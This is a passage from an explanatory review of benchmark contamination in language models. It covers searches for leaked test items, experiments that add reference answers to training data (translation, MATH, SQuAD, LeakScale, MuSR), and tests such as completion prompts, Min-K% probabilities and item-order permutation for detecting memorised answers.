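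Developers can avoid the problem by training a second model without the flagged text and giving both models the same test, as Jiang and colleagues did in 2024 to evaluate n-gram filters. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the midtraining of Olmo 3. The version trained on contaminated data scored substantially higher than the clean version on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, and on Minerva, a mathematics test. It scored lower on GSM8K, even though its training data contained the whole benchmark. One explanation is that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test.

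Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of leaked answers, because Ettinger and colleagues also removed the benchmarks' training portions, including more than 60,000 examples for DROP. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer relevant examples.

Retraining without leaked test items is also only as reliable as the search used to find them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examines a filter that selects training text and improves benchmark scores. The paper tests whether leaked test items explain the improvement by deleting every document that shares a 13-gram with the benchmarks, 0.13% of 630 million documents, and training new models. It concludes that these models cannot have memorised the test items. That conclusion is too strong, because a reworded copy of a question and its answer may share no 13-gram with the original.

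### What searches miss

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how many leaks a search for matching text misses. The study covers 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and six benchmarks. Two reviewers compared pairs of training and test problems without knowing which search methods had flagged them. On three collections held out for the final check, exact matching produced no false positives but found only 7% of the confirmed leaks. Adding a search for n-gram overlap raised this to 30%, but about three in ten of the pairs it flagged were not leaks.

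Most of the leaks were therefore semantic duplicates. Researchers can look for these by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. With a loose similarity threshold, Xin found 99% of the leaks, but only 16% of the flagged pairs were real leaks. In a separate sample of 80 training problems, this threshold would have removed 59, and the reviewers judged 52 of those to be different from the benchmark problems. Mathematics problems often reuse the same few templates, so different problems can look very similar.

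A combination of these searches and a language model that judged many of the candidate pairs found 98% of the leaks, and 98% of the pairs it flagged were real. However, the reviewers only saw pairs that at least one of the searches had proposed. The figures therefore leave out leaks that every search missed, so exact matching may find even less than 7% of all leaks.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a leak. Xin treats a problem with the same template but different numbers as a different problem. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that allows for substituted words, counts such a problem as "template leakage", as when "Alice has 8 pens" becomes "Alice has 5 pens". A model can't answer the new version by recalling the old answer, but it may recall the steps that lead to it. Recalling the steps inflates the score only if the benchmark is supposed to measure how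 well the model can find them itself.

Searching by meaning also takes a lot of compute. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) covers only a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. *K2-Horizon* relies on matching text and notes that this will miss paraphrased or translated test items. This is a serious gap for K2-Horizon's corpus, because about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic and it includes machine-generated questions and answers translated into nine languages.

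The same weakness affects other kinds of reference answer. If a newspaper reports that almost two thirds of Americans support a policy, a search for the pollster's table, which gives the figure as 64%, will not find the article, but a model could still learn the result from it.

Outsiders cannot search the training corpora of most commercial models. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a web search engine instead. It assumes that if a question is online, at least one model has probably trained on it. In a validation test, web search was more accurate than exact searches of public corpora at identifying which questions were online. But developers discard much of what they crawl, and they also train on private material that no search engine covers. Even if the assumption is right, finding a question online does not show which model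 trained on it, and therefore which model's score to doubt.

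## Experiments that add reference answers to training data

Researchers who add test items to a training corpus themselves know exactly which answers each model has trained on. They can measure the effect of exposure directly by training a second model on the same corpus without those items. Each comparison needs extra training runs, so most researchers use small models, and many add more copies of the test than would usually leak by accident.

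### Which part has to leak

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained one version on the ordinary corpus alone, a second on the corpus plus the input text of every test item (such as the news article in a summarisation test), and a third on the corpus plus each input followed by the test's prompt and the reference answer. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

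| Test | Measure | Ordinary corpus | Input added | Input, prompt and answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | ROUGE-1 | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | Word overlap (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | Accuracy | 48.34% | 54.89% | 51.02% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Accuracy | 22.87% | 23.03% | 23.13% |

The leaked answers raised scores on the summaries and the reading questions, which both require the model to write text. But about half of the gain in summarising came from the articles alone. One likely reason is that training on more than 11,000 extra news articles makes a small model better at news in general, whether or not the articles belong to a test.

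The other two results provide little evidence about the effect of leaked answers. On SST-2, adding the input alone helped more than adding the input with its label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added prompts acted as noise because the texts are so short. However, 56% of the reviews are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. On MMLU, every version scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

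Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of training on test items from the effect of training on similar ones. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on complete test items, then trained it on the benchmark's training set. They trained a control model the same way, but replaced the test items with an equal number of items from outside the test.

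On CNN/Daily Mail, the model scored 27.22 on ROUGE-1 without the extra pretraining, 29.84 after pretraining on the test items and 29.81 after pretraining on the control items. Practice with news summaries therefore explains almost the whole gain. The test items themselves contributed more on the Children's Book Test, in which a model fills in a word missing from a story. Accuracy was 19.41% without the extra pretraining, 44.19% with the control items and 52.06% with the test items, so about 8 of the 33 points gained came from the test items themselves.

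Palavalli and colleagues also trained a model on XSum's reference summaries from the test set without their articles. ROUGE-1 fell from 26.28 to 24.50. Training on summaries from outside the test set, again without their articles, lowered it to 24.31. The format probably caused both drops, because the model was trained to write summaries without seeing an article.

Translation allows a more direct comparison, because each test item has a source text and a reference translation that can leak separately. Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and used the 2023 WMT test as the leaked material. To avoid training every model from scratch, they saved copies of an uncontaminated model partway through training, then continued training from each copy with test sentences replacing at most 5% of the data in a batch (the group of texts a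 model processes before each adjustment of its parameters).

Paired exposure raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller model's by about 9. The table gives some of the larger model's scores after it saw 100 copies of each sentence late in training.

| Translation | No exposure | Question-only | Reference-only | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.59 | 33.47 | 35.66 | 47.56 |
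| English to Czech | 22.65 | 22.86 | 26.02 | 44.86 |
| English to Russian | 15.42 | 14.54 | 15.53 | 27.61 |
| Hebrew to English | 38.62 | 36.72 | 39.94 | 59.93 |

In these four cases, training on the reference alone raised scores by 0.1 to 3.4 points, while training on the paired sentences raised them by 12 to 22. When the two sentences were in the corpus as separate documents, scores rose more than with the reference alone but less than with the pair, and they rose further if both sentences were in the same batch.

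These results may not carry over to coding benchmarks. A model asked to fix a bug receives the broken program, which is nearly identical to the repaired version it may have trained on. The shared code could prompt the model to recall the fix, whereas a German sentence shares few words with its English translation.

### Memorisation or better translation

Professional translations are also good training material, so some of the extra BLEU points might reflect a real improvement. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the 2024 WMT test, after removing any sentence already in the corpus. Better translation ability would raise a model's scores on both tests, whereas memorising the 2023 answers would raise only its 2023 score.

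The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's published scores, averaged over four language pairs (English into German, English into Russian, English into Ukrainian, and Czech into Ukrainian). In each case, paired exposure came late in training.

| Copies of the 2023 test | Gain on the leaked 2023 test | Gain on the new 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 2.7 |

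With a single copy, the gain on the new test was two thirds as large as the gain on the leaked test, so better translation could explain most of the effect. English-to-Russian translation improved more on the new test than on the leaked one. Further copies hardly raised the score on the new test, but the score on the leaked test kept rising. With 100 copies, the gain on the new test was only about a sixth as large as the gain on the leaked one. These comparisons are approximate because, as Kocyigit and colleagues point out, an extra BLEU point does not represent the same improvement at every score.

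They also tested Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which they had deliberately left out of the corpus. Paired exposure had almost no effect on the scores for these languages. After 100 copies, the larger model's score for Wolof to English rose from 1.5 to 1.8. Apparently a model needs some ability in a language before leaked translations from it can improve its score.

### Starting from a clean corpus

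An experiment underestimates the exposure effect if the supposedly clean model has already trained on the test. Kocyigit and colleagues searched their corpus first and removed 681 of the roughly 10,000 sentence pairs in the 2023 test because the corpus already contained one or both halves of each pair.

Jiang and colleagues didn't remove test items already in the training corpus for their main experiments, which may have affected their result on AG News, a benchmark in which models sort news stories by topic. Adding the test items to the corpus made little difference to the score. The model trained without the added items already outscored OpenAI's GPT-2 models, although those did better on most of the other tests. Jiang and colleagues think the corpus may have contained AG News from the start.

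Jiang and colleagues also tried removing contamination by using several n-gram rules to delete between about 3% and more than 30% of the corpus, then training new models on what remained. The scores followed no consistent pattern, and some models trained with over 30% of the data removed did about as well as the original. They conclude that the rules delete many documents that are not contaminated. A model this small may also have gained little from any genuine leaks, in which case even a perfect filter would have made little difference.

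Jiang and colleagues also tested the audits in which developers compare a model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. They took the model trained on every SQuAD question and its answer, and sorted the questions using Meta's rule for Llama 2. The model scored 10.21 on the "dirty" questions and 11.37 on the rest. An auditor would have concluded that contamination did not help, even though it had raised the model's overall score from 9.07 to 11.45. The comparison failed because the answers to the unflagged questions were also in the training data.

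### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier repetition. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write full solutions, and a program checked whether the final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The program needed correcting because it initially accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own solutions.

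Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. With around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. A single copy changed how well the models predicted the text of the reference solutions, but did not help them write correct solutions.

To measure this, Schaeffer and colleagues used cross entropy, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each token of the reference. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve that describes how cross entropy falls as developers spend more computing power on training:

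cross entropy = E + C₀ × compute^(−α)

E is the level that remains however much computing power the developers use. They estimated it at 3.594 for training without contamination. Almost all the models trained on at least one copy were already below this, so on this estimate no amount of uncontaminated training would match the effect of one copy. But the estimate extrapolates from five small models to unlimited computing power, and it concerns how well models predict particular solutions, not how well they solve problems.

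The threshold of 100 copies also depends on corpus size. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies total 140 million. Schaeffer and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so these copies make up about 2% of the corpus for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, like that of the K2-Horizon models, they would make up less than 0.001%.

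Kocyigit and colleagues found an effect from far fewer copies. A single copy late in training raised their larger model's German-to-English BLEU score from 33.59 to 37.15. That model is more than 20 times the size of the largest one that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. The scoring also matters, because BLEU gives partial credit for a half-memorised sentence, while a half-remembered solution to a mathematics problem usually ends in a wrong answer and scores nothing.

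Repetition can also damage a model. In the experiments with GPT-2-small, scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first but declined beyond about 10 copies, and at 20 copies some were lower than with no contamination. For news summaries, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, rose with every increase in copies because the model used more of the reference's words. But scores on UniEval, an automatic measure of qualities such as coherence and relevance, eventually fell.

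Kocyigit and colleagues saw the same rise and fall for a few languages, but for most languages the gain from paired exposure kept growing up to 100 copies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the turning point may depend on model size and corpus size.

### When the answers appear in training

A model's score on leaked items is highest just after it trains on them. When Kocyigit and colleagues added 100 copies of the German–English test early in training, the larger model's score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late exposure caused a smaller jump but left a higher final score. One explanation is that developers reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training proceeds. Text seen early would therefore change the model more, but the adjustments that follow would also be larger and partly undo that change.

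Spreading the copies across training had the greatest final effect. It is also the most realistic arrangement, since developers usually shuffle their data. Experiments that add the test at the end of pretraining, like the one by Palavalli and colleagues, exaggerate the effect of an early leak, as critics commonly point out, but they may underestimate the effect of the same number of copies scattered through the corpus. Kocyigit and colleagues caution that training software limits the size of each update to the model, which may have weakened the effect of copies packed closely together.

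Training on more fresh text weakens the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text without adding more copies of the test. The extra text improved uncontaminated models' predictions of the MATH solutions but worsened those of heavily contaminated models. It began to do harm at 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter models, but at just one copy for the 93-million-parameter models. Larger models therefore lost the benefit of a leak more easily, at least within this narrow range of sizes.

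They also found that later training on the benchmark's legitimate training problems could lower performance on the test. This later training improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, and worsened them in models that had trained on more. On problems with altered numbers, which none of the models had trained on, it improved predictions in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were therefore getting better at new problems while forgetting the leaked solutions. A developer who looked only at the test result might mistake this for a failure of the later training.

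Leaks in the later stages of training need fewer copies to raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 42.47% to 53.27%.

### Why long answers are harder to recall

Reproducing a memorised proof is harder than recalling a single letter to answer a multiple-choice question, because the model has to choose the right token hundreds of times in a row, and one wrong token can make the rest of its output diverge from the proof.

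Suppose that each token has a 0.99 probability of following the memorised answer. The model would then reproduce a 30-token translation in full 74% of the time (0.99^30), a 100-token answer 37% of the time, and a 400-token answer only 2% of the time.

This assumes that the risk is the same at every token. In practice, the risk usually falls, because a model that has already written half of a memorised solution has more text to prompt the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of their models, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, at position t in the solution, was roughly

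E + A × t^(−α)

E is now the part of the risk that never goes away, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α is how quickly it shrinks. Adding up the risk over an answer of T tokens gives the approximate probability that the model completes it:

P(T) = exp[−E × (T − 1) − A × (T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

The 0.99 example corresponds to E ≈ 0.01 and A = 0. Whenever E is above zero, the model becomes very unlikely to complete long answers. If E is close to zero but α is no more than 1, the chance of success falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is above 1 instead, the risk shrinks fast enough that the model can complete answers of any length. For instance, with E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 1.5, the model completes a 100-token answer 41% of the time and a 400-token answer 39% of the time, and the figure never falls below 37% however long the answer is. Schaeffer and colleagues call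 this "deterministic lock-in" and associate it with heavy contamination.

The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so one that gives every memorised token a probability of 0.99 would reproduce the whole answer every time, whatever its length. The 37% and 2% figures apply at a temperature of 1, where the model chooses each token according to its probability.

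The experiments fit this account. When the largest model had trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated nearly all correct answers on problems with solutions of around 400 tokens. Across all the problems, the same increase roughly halved the scores of models trained on up to 10 copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

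Schaeffer and colleagues describe a high temperature as a "truth serum" that removes the benefit of memorised answers. This seems too strong as a general rule. Even the lightly contaminated models lost half their score, so a drop does not prove contamination. And a model that gives memorised tokens a probability of almost 1 would keep reproducing them at a temperature of 1.

### Whether the gain survives rewording

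Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their models on altered versions of the MATH problems, changing either the wording or the numbers, but not both. With up to 316 copies in training, no model solved more than 0.04% of either kind, about the same as with no exposure. The models had memorised the solutions but could recall them only in response to the original wording.

Singh reached a very different result in *LeakScale*. Each of its 2,048 tasks contains a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model gets four candidate values and a unique code, and a private list gives the correct value for each code. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that has not trained on the list can only guess.

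Singh trained two adapters for each model and type of task. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. One adapter was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so Singh could compare accuracy on each task with and without its answer in the training data. This rules out easier tasks as the reason for higher accuracy on leaked ones. The next table shows how many percentage points the leaked answers added to accuracy.

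| Model and task | Accuracy without exposure | Gain, original task | Gain, reworded | Gain, fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Rewording the tasks made almost no difference, and the exposed adapters stayed ahead even when the tables and fields had different names. This is less surprising because the code and its correct value are the same in all three versions. A model that has learned which value goes with which code can answer without using the rest of the task. In the MATH experiment, the reworded problem contained no such code to prompt the memorised solution.

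We also can't infer much about ordinary leaks from the size of these gains. Singh repeated each answer many times (32 in each of two formats), but ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, which probably reduced the gains. The experiment does show that leaked information can raise scores on tasks whose wording the model has never trained on.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. It compares versions of Meta's Llama 2 on original and paraphrased questions. Models that had trained on the test were 18.7 percentage points more accurate on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the clean model's gap. Models that had trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training portion showed practically no such gap. This comparison leaves out any benefit that carries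 over to the paraphrased questions, because that benefit raises both scores and cancels out.

Leaked answers can also raise a model's score when they don't come from the benchmark itself. Palavalli and colleagues replaced the SQuAD reference answers in the training data with answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The trained model's answers exactly matched the reference 52.72% of the time, compared with 53.38% when the real answers leaked and 50.63% when the model was trained on other questions with GPT-3.5's answers. The replacement was a smaller change than it might seem, because most SQuAD answers are only a few words long and three quarters of GPT-3.5's were identical to the reference.

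### Learning from semantic duplicates

Training on a reworded test item might teach a model to solve similar problems, not just that item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* investigates this by dividing each of three benchmarks in half. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. If scores rise on both halves but not on the control, the model has learned something about this type of question that does not extend much further, which the researchers call shallow generalisation.

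The pattern was clearest on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy began at 66.0%. After training on exact copies of half the items, it was 87.9% on those items and 87.3% on the others. After training on semantic duplicates instead, it was between 85.7% and 87.9% on both halves. Scores barely changed on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but the model scored close to chance there from the start, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

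Memorised answers can't explain the rise on the other half of MuSR, because Olmo 3 had not trained on those items. For each training item, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, to write out the reasoning, and Olmo 3 trained on this reasoning. They found that a better teacher produced larger gains. Part of the rise may therefore come from Olmo 3 learning a good method for solving these mysteries from Claude. This would be less likely if a web page leaked only the question and a short answer.

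The other benchmarks gave mixed results:

| Benchmark and training | Half used in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, no extra training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
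| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Semantic duplicates hardly helped with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one heavily altered kind of duplicate lowered scores on both halves to about 28%. On MBPP, the Python exercises, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, as memorisation would predict. Semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves and raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by nearly 12 points. The improvement on a different benchmark suggests that this generalisation was not shallow.

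Olmo 3 was also a poor starting point for two of these tests. The researchers found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Allen Institute has since corrected this. In the parts of the training data they searched, the researchers also found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best of the standard filters they tried would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

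In a final experiment, the researchers tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. From their MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which they replaced with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models outscored the clean ones by 13 to 17 percentage points on the duplicated items and by 10 to 11 on the other half of the benchmark.

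This dose is probably high for most benchmarks. MBPP contains short, common exercises that many people have written independently, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse at MuSR during training, from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The two Qwen models provide better evidence because their clean versions improved and the contaminated versions still scored much higher at the end of training.

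### Why the experiments disagree

The models trained on MATH did not improve on reworded questions, while those in the other experiments improved considerably. One difference between the experiments is what the models could learn from the leaked answers. A MATH solution is a long text tied to one problem, a *LeakScale* answer is a single fact attached to a code, and Claude's reasoning about a mystery demonstrates a method that works on other mysteries.

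The models in the three experiments also differed in what they could already do. Without contamination, the models with up to 344 million parameters could solve almost none of the MATH problems, so they probably lacked the skill to turn a memorised solution into a general method. The models in the other two experiments had at least 7 billion parameters and could already follow instructions and write code.

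The stage of training may also matter. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the test into pretraining data that was mostly ordinary web text. The others fine-tuned finished models on data in the same format as the test, which teaches a model how to respond to such questions as well as the answers themselves. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

### From small models to frontier models

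The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters, and the largest in the pretraining experiments had 8 billion. These experiments, like the one by Wei and colleagues, cannot settle whether larger models' stronger memorisation outweighs the dilution of leaked answers in a larger corpus. On average, paired exposure raised translation scores 2.5 times as much in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one, but Kocyigit and colleagues warn that the effect might not keep growing in larger models.

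A strong model also has less to gain from leaked answers. The small models could rise from almost nothing to a near-perfect score on MATH because they could not solve the problems themselves. Their results therefore show how much of a test a model can memorise, but not how much a leak would raise the score of a model that is already good at the task.

Deliberate repetition also differs from natural contamination. A hundred copies is plausible, since the typical HumanEval problem appears about that often on GitHub, but natural copies vary. Some omit the answer or contain mistakes, and few use the exact prompt that the evaluators will use. Palavalli and colleagues found no visible benefit from leaking the SQuAD test in a different format. When they turned it into multiple-choice questions before adding it to the training data, the model gave an exactly matching answer 48.08% of the time, compared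 with 51.30% for a model trained on other questions in the same altered format.

Many of the estimates also come from a single training run. Kocyigit and colleagues used one random initialization and one data order for each model size, and noticed that scores for individual languages varied between checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and Singh trained one adapter for each condition. Large effects, such as a gain of 16 BLEU points, are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. A difference of one or two points might be, and the gains from one copy in the translation experiment were about that size.

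All of these experiments use the reference answer as an answer key. None tests what happens when raters compare a model's reply with a human reply that the model trained on, or when a model predicts survey results it trained on.

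## Testing a finished model for memorised answers

When a developer keeps the training corpus secret, researchers can still look for traces of a reference answer in the finished model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers more than 50 techniques, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. White-box access gives researchers the model's parameters, so they can inspect its internal calculations. Grey-box access gives them the probability the model assigns to each token. Black-box access gives them only the text the model writes, which is all that most companies offer for their leading models.

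### Asking for the rest of an item

The simplest test, which needs only black-box access, is to show the model the start of a test item and ask it to continue. One GSM8K question begins "Jack has a stack of books that is 12 inches thick." A model that never trained on this question could continue with the books' weight or price. If it instead gives the original's next details, that 80 pages make an inch and that Jack has 6 books, it has very probably trained on a copy, because the opening doesn't imply those numbers.

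Golchin and Surdeanu, in *Time Travel in LLMs*, also gave the model the names of the dataset and the portion the item came from. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, point out that this helps only if those names were in the training corpus with the items. A developer who adds test items during fine-tuning may leave the names out.

In 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used a completion test on Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. They compared the models' completions with the original text using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. They concluded that contamination had made the results of reinforcement learning on these models unreliable.

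Lan and colleagues ran a similar test on the training portion of MATH, which a Qwen2.5 mathematics model had definitely trained on. They showed the model the first 40% of each question, let it write 16 continuations and kept the one closest to the real text. The average overlap was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 38.6% of the questions, at least one continuation ended in the correct answer, although most of the question was missing. When they reworded the questions first, the overlap fell to 0.27 and the share of correct answers to 19.1%. The test therefore works much less well if the training corpus contained a paraphrase.

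The usual version of this test also checks memory of the question, not of the reference answer. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the response to a question and not the question itself, so a fine-tuned model could have memorised the response and still be unable to complete the question. To test for the reference answer, researchers can show the model the whole question and the opening of the human answer, then compare its continuation with the rest of that answer. In its audit of a coding benchmark, for example, OpenAI questioned models repeatedly to look for gold patches they could reproduce.

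### Guessing a hidden option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, devised a black-box test for multiple-choice questions. They hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and a hidden fourth. Knowing the capital doesn't reveal which other places the question writer chose. If the model fills in the hidden option, say Auckland, and does the same for many other questions, it was probably trained on those questions.

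Landgrebe and Smith write that some commercial models could fill in hidden answer options, which they consider hard to explain unless the models had seen the benchmark. How hard it is to explain depends on how predictable the options were. A model could easily guess the option missing from "spring, summer, winter", for example. Researchers therefore need to know how often a model correctly guesses hidden options in comparable questions that it can't have trained on.

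A correct guess also shows only that the model trained on the list of options, which may have appeared without the answer key.

### Measuring token probabilities

With grey-box access, researchers can measure how strongly a model expects the reference answer, even if it would never write that answer itself. This is the usual approach to membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus. The simplest measure is the average log probability of the tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a variant called Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens:

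Min-K% score = (1/m) × sum of log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

The sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and m is the number of tokens in that group. Researchers usually set k to 20. A text that the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, such as a name or an unusual adjective. Training on the text makes those words more probable.

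Suppose a human translation has ten tokens, so the score depends on the two least probable. If the model was not trained on the translation, it gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and the score is −4.26. After training on it, the model gives them 0.4 and 0.5, and the score rises to −0.80. But a sentence about a meeting that starts at nine might also score −0.80 without being in the training data, because every word in it is easy to predict.

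Researchers have tried to correct for predictable text by comparing the score with a second model's score, with the scores of reworded versions, or with how far a compression program can shrink the text. These corrections rely on their own assumptions, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the right threshold can change with the model family, how the model divides text into tokens, and the texts used for comparison.

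Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that it scores a random text from the corpus higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The poor results on Pythia's pretraining text mentioned earlier came from methods of this kind. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) recounts two explanations that Duan and colleagues gave for those results: the models had trained on most passages only about once, and many passages outside the corpus had near-duplicates inside it.

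### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the items in a benchmark's file to test whether a model trained on that file. Despite the term "Black-Box" in the title, the test needs token probabilities. Researchers calculate the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffle the items many times and calculate the probability of each new order. A model that trained on the file should give the published order a higher probability than the shuffled ones, because each item helps it to predict the next.

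A model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order, provided that the benchmark's authors arranged the items arbitrarily. For such a model, the published order is just one more shuffle. If researchers compare it with 99 others, it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The p-value, which is the probability of so high a rank by luck, is

p = (1 + shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

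If none of the 99 shuffled orders is as probable under the model as the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01. This limit on false positives holds for any model and for benchmarks of any difficulty, because every comparison uses the same model and the same items. Predictable text raises the probability of all 100 orders, so the test needs no control texts, a rare advantage among these methods.

The guarantee fails if the published items are sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model might then assign a higher probability to that order without having trained on the file. Braun also notes that the test detects only the file as a whole. It misses paraphrases, files in a different format and items that entered the corpus one at a time. It could detect training on a WMT test file from GitHub, but not on the r/AskDocs replies in their original threads. A positive result also does not establish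 that the answers leaked, because training on a file containing only the questions could produce the same result.

### Short answers and long human texts

These methods work poorly on short reference answers. If a model answers "160" to the question about Jack's books, it may have memorised the answer or calculated it by multiplying 12 by 80 and dividing by 6. A model that can do the calculation will also assign "160" a high probability, so a high probability doesn't show which it did.

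Long human texts make better evidence, because people can express the same thing in many ways. Suppose a model that was not trained on a doctor's 100-token reply had an 80% chance of choosing each token as the doctor did. It would reproduce the whole reply about once in 5 billion attempts (0.8^100). Oddities such as spelling mistakes or an unusual comparison make a coincidence even less likely.

Reciting a reference answer suggests that a model trained on it only if the model could not have produced the same wording for another reason. Legal notices and famous quotations appear on thousands of pages, so reciting one doesn't show that a model trained on a particular benchmark. A gold patch that adds one missing check may have only one sensible form, while a longer patch may include the programmer's own comments and variable names. For survey results, a well-informed model might guess that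 about 40% of people chose an option, but it is unlikely to give the exact percentages for all four options on many questions.

A model's failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence about memorisation than a successful recitation, because models don't always reproduce memorised answers word for word. Developers' later training also makes models less likely to recite memorised text unprompted.

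### Choosing control texts

All the tests except the item-order test require comparison texts that the model did not train on. Researchers often use texts published after the training cutoff, which are easy to find and certain to be new. But if they compare r/AskDocs replies from 2022 with replies from 2026, the model could give the later replies lower probabilities just because they mention new drugs or illnesses. Das and colleagues, whose work Braun describes, showed that a simple classifier could separate the older texts from the newer ones in several popular test collections without using the language model.

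Braun sets a strict requirement for control texts. If there were no contamination, someone who had only the texts should be unable to tell better than by chance which were controls. Three arrangements come close:

- Researchers divide a pool of items at random before training and add only one half to the corpus. Only this meets the requirement exactly, but it requires control of the training.
- They commission new items that match the old ones. The makers of GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems, matched GSM8K on how often people solve the problems, how many steps they take and how large the answers are.
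- They use a portion that the developers of a corpus held back. This can fail if the developers sorted documents by date, because topics change over time.

For a translation benchmark, a suitable control might be unpublished translations by the same translators of sentences from the same newspapers. Few benchmarks have such a set. Researchers can check the controls they do have by splitting them randomly in half and running the detector on the two halves. It should find no difference between them.

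### Why reasoning models are harder to test

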